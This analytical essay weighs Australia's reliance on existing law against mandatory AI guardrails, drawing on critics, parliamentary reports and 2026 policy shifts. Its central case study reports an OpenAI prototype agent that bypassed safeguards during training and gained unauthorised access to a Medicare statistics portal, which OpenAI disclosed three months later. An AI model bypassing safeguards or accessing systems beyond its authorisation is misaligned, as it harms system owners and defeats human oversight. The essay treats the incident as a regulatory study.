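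The legal scholars and lawyers who criticised the plan mostly doubted that existing law was in good enough condition for the government to rely on it. Goldenfein and colleagues said the government's confidence in existing law would be more credible if it had a plan for its backlog of unfinished reforms. They listed privacy, consumer protection, copyright, the digital duty of care and automated government decisions after Robodebt, a scheme that used automation to raise unlawful welfare debts. In the Scimex collection, Rob Nicholls of the University of Sydney welcomed the idea of amending existing laws but saw little political appetite for it, noting that Treasury had consulted on new competition rules for digital platforms in 2024 and had not published the submissions.

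Perhaps the most damaging criticism of the plan is that relying on existing laws obliges the government to keep them up to date. It is damaging because it accepts the government's method.

Goldenfein and colleagues also called Australia out of step with other countries, including South Korea, Japan and China. Their comparison is loose because the rules differ in scope. The EU's rules bind companies across the economy, for example, while the Canadian rules they cite apply to the federal government's own systems.

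Two weeks after the launch, Russ-Smith, Motsi-Omoijiade and Lazarus called that position "false hope" in *Australia's national plan says existing laws are enough to regulate AI*, an article in The Conversation. They argued that existing laws were failing victims of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Because that material is already illegal in Australia, the example better supports preventive duties on developers, such as keeping abuse material out of training data, than a new prohibition. The article also called for a system that does not depend on individuals suing wealthy corporations under outdated laws. The rejected job applicant is in that position.

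The Law Council of Australia, the legal profession's main national body, had taken a milder position before the plan. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), it said current law might not adequately remedy some AI harms, and it supported preventive rules if they were flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, compared the plan to the "light touch" privacy principles of 2000, which he considers a failure caused by poor design and industry lobbying.

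Ed Husic, the minister behind the guardrails consultation, had left the ministry by the time the plan appeared. Walsh asked why the government had backtracked on regulation that Husic had "vocally supported". The parliamentary case otherwise rests largely on the Senate report of a year earlier. The committee majority, the Greens and Pocock all wanted binding rules of some kind, and even the Coalition dissenters would have accepted an Act if amendments failed.

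### Public opinion

Goldenfein and colleagues wrote that more than 75% of Australians want AI regulation, but they gave no sample size or question wording. The figure does not settle the argument over the guardrails, because someone who wants AI regulated might be satisfied with stronger privacy law.

A University of Queensland survey included an option closer to the actual proposal. Good Ancestors told the Senate committee that mandatory auditing of AI before release was the second most common priority among respondents. This suggests that people like the idea behind guardrails 4 and 10, but choosing a priority from a list does not show how much cost or delay they would accept.

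### Duplication, vagueness and small firms

Opponents of an AI Act said it would duplicate existing duties. The broadcaster SBS told the Senate committee that Australia already had relevant frameworks, and the Financial Services Council warned of red tape in industries with their own rules. They have a point where a regulator already checks products before sale. The department's answer was to let a sector's own law take precedence. That works less well in finance, where existing duties may cover only some guardrails and officials would have to compare the two sets of rules in detail. The department itself expected to need a "mapping exercise" before an Act could take effect smoothly, which partly supports the Productivity Commission's argument for reviewing existing law first. Duplication is a much weaker objection to regulating the CV scanner, because its developer has no equivalent duty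 to test it.

The high-risk test was a more serious weakness, and supporters of the guardrails said so. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (HTI 2024) noted that "high-risk AI" has no generally understood meaning and asked for a clear statutory definition. Per Capita, in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), supported an AI Act but wanted it to list the high-risk activities. Respondents to the government's 2023 consultation had also warned that organisations might underestimate risk when they assess themselves.

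The Senate committee sensibly proposed keeping the principles and adding a non-exhaustive list of examples. Both the Law Council and the Tech Council supported this. Including recruitment in the list would remove most of the doubt about CV scanners, though a rostering tool might remain a borderline case. Defining AI itself is harder. Javaan Chahl, an engineering professor, told Scimex that it is almost impossible to write a definition that is precise enough for a court but doesn't cover ordinary software. McGrath and Reynolds had raised a similar problem with electoral law, where a broad definition could cover predictive text.

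The burden on small firms depends on whether they build AI or buy it. A start-up that sells a CV scanner would have had to pay for testing, records and a conformity assessment, and the department did not estimate the cost. It suggested simpler paperwork, but that would have reduced only part of the expense. The Senate committee's answer about wealthy developers does not resolve this problem, because the proposed definition of general-purpose AI was broad enough to include a start-up adapting someone else's model.

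Under mandatory guardrails, a small employer that bought the scanner would have had to monitor it and inform applicants, but would also have received test results and a description of the scanner's limits from the developer. Under current law, the employer can be liable for discrimination by a product it has no means of checking.

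## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

In 2024 and 2025 both sides were mostly arguing from predictions. The government expected existing laws and specialist regulators to cope with AI, while its critics expected regulators to act too late, especially with frontier models. In June 2026 an AI agent (a model that takes actions on its own) got into an Australian government website, which provided an actual case to test these predictions against.

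### Can existing laws reach frontier developers before harm occurs?

On 18 June 2026 an agent built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for data about Australia's universal health scheme. The model was a prototype that bypassed safeguards during its training, according to CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian Government in September by emailing a generic public inbox.

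The breach was less serious than the phrase "Medicare hack" suggests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described its direct effects as minor, though he also called it "completely unacceptable". Ministers worried more about the precedent and the three-month delay before the warning. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said it was the first incident of its kind that a company had reported to any government. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said AI had cut the time needed to exploit a software flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If Burke's figure is roughly right, a warning that late is almost useless.

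Existing law did little about OpenAI's breach. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it is not clear the breach was illegal. Several Australian AI experts wanted the authorities to prosecute OpenAI. When a journalist asked whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The difficulty is probably intention, because computer offences generally assume a person who means to break in, and a company whose agent breaks in during training can reply that nobody meant it to. Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

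In September the government asked its agencies for a rapid review. On 10 November it released and accepted all 18 of their recommendations, but it withheld the full report, apparently on national security grounds. The reviewers proposed that AI companies report cyber incidents and "misaligned" behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. They also suggested criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their model from doing something harmful that it then does. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the reviewers asked the government to "consider" mandatory reporting and criminal penalties, so accepting the recommendations commits it only to considering those two measures.

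Even so, the review raises doubts about the National AI Plan's reliance on existing regulators. After examining one incident closely, Commonwealth agencies asked for new reporting duties and possibly new criminal offences. Parliamentarians in Britain, which also relies on existing regulators, have found similar problems. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the British legal landscape "patchy and confused" and objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to deployers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps, including no legal power to access models, weak controls on training, and no mandatory incident reporting.

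None of this proves that the 2024 guardrails would have done better. They could have been in force by June 2026, though only just. Albanese announced a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 in September 2024, the same month as the proposals paper, and the eSafety Commissioner has enforced it since December 2025. At that pace, the guardrails would have taken effect six months before the breach. But the ban was a single rule with a regulator that had existed since 2015, while the guardrails still needed legislation, a workable definition of high-risk AI, qualified assessors and perhaps a new regulator.

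OpenAI would have been harder to bind because it is a foreign laboratory, and only a dedicated AI Act was certain to cover foreign developers. The duties also fit this incident poorly. Guardrails 4 and 10 concerned products about to go on the market, but the agent was a prototype that OpenAI was still training. The risk management duty in guardrail 2 and the training-run disclosure in guardrail 9 fit better because both could apply before release.

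The guardrails also might not have alerted the government to the breach any sooner. Guardrail 8 would have required deployers to report serious failures to developers, which doesn't help when the failure happens inside the developer's own laboratory. Under guardrail 9, the government would have known that a large training run was under way, but not that the model had got into a government website. Parliament might have added a duty to notify the government while turning the guardrails into law. The breach is therefore good evidence that existing law was inadequate for frontier developers, but it only weakly supports the particular rules the government had dropped.

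The November plan applies its duties to any frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, including foreign ones. That gives the government leverage over OpenAI, which has Australian customers, but not over a laboratory that has none. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that in October a bipartisan parliamentary committee wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. The committee also wanted independent experts to work inside the leading companies.

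The full review, if the government publishes it, may show whether existing offences applied to OpenAI. The wording of the bill will determine whether the new duties cover training overseas. It will remain uncertain whether those duties work in practice until an overseas developer has to report something that reflects badly on it.

### Does the government act when gaps appear?

The government's position was already changing before OpenAI told it about the breach. In early July, Andrew Charlton signalled that the government was considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a summary on the independent MP's website. Charlton distinguished everyday harms from frontier risks that could create new kinds of harm.

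On 15 July Albanese promised Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory", with legislation to reach Parliament early in 2027. He also set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the work. In his speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, he admitted that the government's response had until then been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Gadens, called the announcement a significant shift from that piecemeal approach.

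The shift towards mandatory rules was limited. The binding rules Albanese described covered where companies could build data centres, how much power and water those centres used, and whether artists controlled the use of their work in AI training, but he proposed no duty to test models. A July commentary from the ADM+S Centre still described Australia as having decided against mandatory guardrails, and Strategic Analysis Australia's *Australia’s AI complacency* criticised the speech for leaving urgent cyber security risks unaddressed. Albanese also made an argument close to Toby Walsh's criticism of the National AI Plan when he asked his audience to imagine the difference if the world had limited social media a decade earlier.

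A week later six ministers published a list of safety priorities. Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, promised to legislate a digital duty of care that would make AI companies build in safety and address potential harm in advance. They also planned to:

- consult on a second round of privacy reform
- pursue AI safety at work through a forum of government, employers and unions
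- examine consumer law on "surveillance pricing" and on AI agents that buy things
- develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies

Henry Fraser, of Queensland University of Technology's law school, welcomed the renewed energy. But Goldenfein and colleagues had already named every item on the list except the workplace one as unfinished work seven months earlier, and only the duty of care came with a clear promise of legislation.

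The government began considering binding law on frontier model safety after OpenAI's disclosure in September. By 25 September it was discussing mandatory breach reporting as part of the 2027 laws, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). On 10 November Albanese announced six duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. White explained in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the regulator would work alongside the AI Safety Institute, which would carry out the independent evaluations.

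| Subject | Guardrails proposed in 2024 | Duties announced in November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Manage risks throughout a system's life (2) | Identify and manage serious risks | Returned |
| Governance | Publish who is accountable and how (1) | Publish safety and security frameworks | Returned |
| Testing | Developers test before release (4) | Companies allow independent evaluation | Returned, with a firmer role for outsiders |
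| Security | Keep data secure (3) | Security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Returned and widened |
| Incidents | Deployers tell developers (8) | Developers rapidly tell the government | New |
| Future rules | Repeat the assessment periodically (10) | Keep up with standards as technology changes | New |
| Enforcement | Depended on the legal option | A dedicated regulator with "significant" penalties | New |
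| Approval before sale | Conformity assessment and certificate (10) | None announced | Missing |
| Rights of affected people | Human oversight, notice and a way to complain (5, 6, 7) | None announced | Missing |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Covered | Not covered | Missing |

The government has not yet said how large the penalties would be. It defines frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge but sets no numerical threshold, so a company slightly behind the leaders cannot yet tell whether it is covered. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the people capable of testing these models would come from.

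The missing rows matter most to someone like the job applicant whom a CV scanner rejected. The scanner's seller is probably not a frontier developer. If the scanner runs on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to manage serious risks, but few people would expect those risks to include bias in one employer's shortlist. The July priorities offer the applicant little help either, because the workplace forum has so far produced no duty to tell applicants anything.

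Parliament's inquiry has not closed this gap. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was asked to examine, among other things, whether existing laws were adequate, and to finish by 30 November. It finished early and made more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law yet. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported on 24 November that the committee supported an AI safety regulator and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. The committee also asked the government to "encourage" employers to consult staff before introducing new AI tools, which is much weaker than guardrails 6 and 7.

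People can read this history as a success for the flexible approach. The National AI Plan had promised intervention if it became necessary. The government learned of a specific gap in September and announced a remedy for it about two months later. The remedy applied to the few companies that build frontier models, so a start-up selling rostering software, for example, would not have to pay for a conformity assessment. By then, the government's AI Safety Institute had started testing frontier systems and had finished a project on the risks of several AI agents interacting. The Productivity Commission had recommended roughly this order, with the government identifying gaps before acting to fill them.

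The less flattering account is that the government acted only after a breach. It already knew of the general danger, because its own department had proposed testing frontier models and disclosing large training runs in 2024. The breach did little damage only by luck. The government has so far announced a bill, not passed a law. If the bill arrives in early 2027 as planned, Australia will have had no binding safety duties for frontier developers for at least eight months after the incident and more than two years after the department first proposed some.

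The critics' account explains more of the timing. In July, when Albanese could choose freely what to make mandatory, he chose data centres and copyright. The government added model safety after OpenAI's email. Charlton's remarks count a little against this account, because they show that ministers were already considering stronger powers, so the frontier duties might have come anyway.

A fairer test of the flexible approach would be a gap in the law that attracts little publicity. The privacy reforms and a right to an explanation for job applicants are two possible examples. If the government legislates on these without a scandal, the claim that it acts when existing law falls short will be much easier to believe.

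### Do binding rules deter investment and adoption?

The government's 2025 plan imposed no new duties on AI companies, and one of its stated aims was to reassure global investors. In 2026 the government presented new duties as good for investment. Albanese said in July that getting the standards right would "enhance our appeal to international investors", and in November the government said its six planned duties for frontier AI companies would build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The change of message proves little, because governments tend to describe whatever they are doing as good for investment. It was also incomplete, since Albanese warned in the same July speech that trying to legislate for every risk could mean missing out on investment altogether.

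Albanese was willing to require large new data centres to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and put at least as much energy into it as they take out. The government evidently thinks companies will bear these substantial costs to get Australian land, sunlight and political stability. In August Albanese told the Business Council of Australia that he wanted frontier AI investment and large training centres, but not if it meant losing public acceptance, according to MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026). The joint committee also supported training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies involved, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

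Industry's first response to the November duties was mild. OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had already told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory incident reporting. But OpenAI had just apologised for the breach and had little room to object, so its support is weak evidence of what other developers would accept. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. Arabia named copyright licensing as the main barrier to training models in Australia. If that is right, investment in training is deterred most by a rule that the government has promised to strengthen and that was never central to the guardrails.

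Evidence on adoption is thinner. The joint committee found that small and medium businesses wanted to use AI more but lacked the money and capacity. No guardrails were in force at the time, so dropping them did not remove the main obstacles. Guardrails could still have made adoption harder, since firms short of money are the least able to pay for compliance. ADP, a payroll company, reported that 44% of Australian workers used AI several times a week, while only 13% expected it to improve their job responsibilities in the coming year. People apparently use AI without feeling good about it, which weakens the government's claim that adoption depends on trust.

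Other countries' choices give the 2025 decision some support. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Colorado had already postponed its AI law, and South Korea brought its law into force in January 2026 with a grace period before fines. The ADM+S commentary cited Japan's voluntary guidance and said in July that Australia's avoidance of hard regulation appeared to fit international trends. These delays show that other governments also worried about the cost of broad rules, but not how large that cost would be.

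Rules for frontier developers have fared better. Since January 2026, California, home to OpenAI and several of its rivals, has required the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain critical incidents. The companies have not left, though Australia is a smaller market and has less bargaining power than California. California's rules also make Albanese's description of Australia as a "first mover" slightly exaggerated.

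The Australian duties are not yet law, so nobody can observe their effect. Once they are, the useful evidence will be whether frontier companies release models later in Australia than elsewhere, and whether data centre projects go ahead on the terms their backers proposed before November 2026. The cost of the original guardrails is harder to measure, because Australia never adopted them. The closest comparison would be between small firms that sell recruitment or similar software in Australia and those that sell it in Europe or South Korea, once the rules there have applied for a few years.
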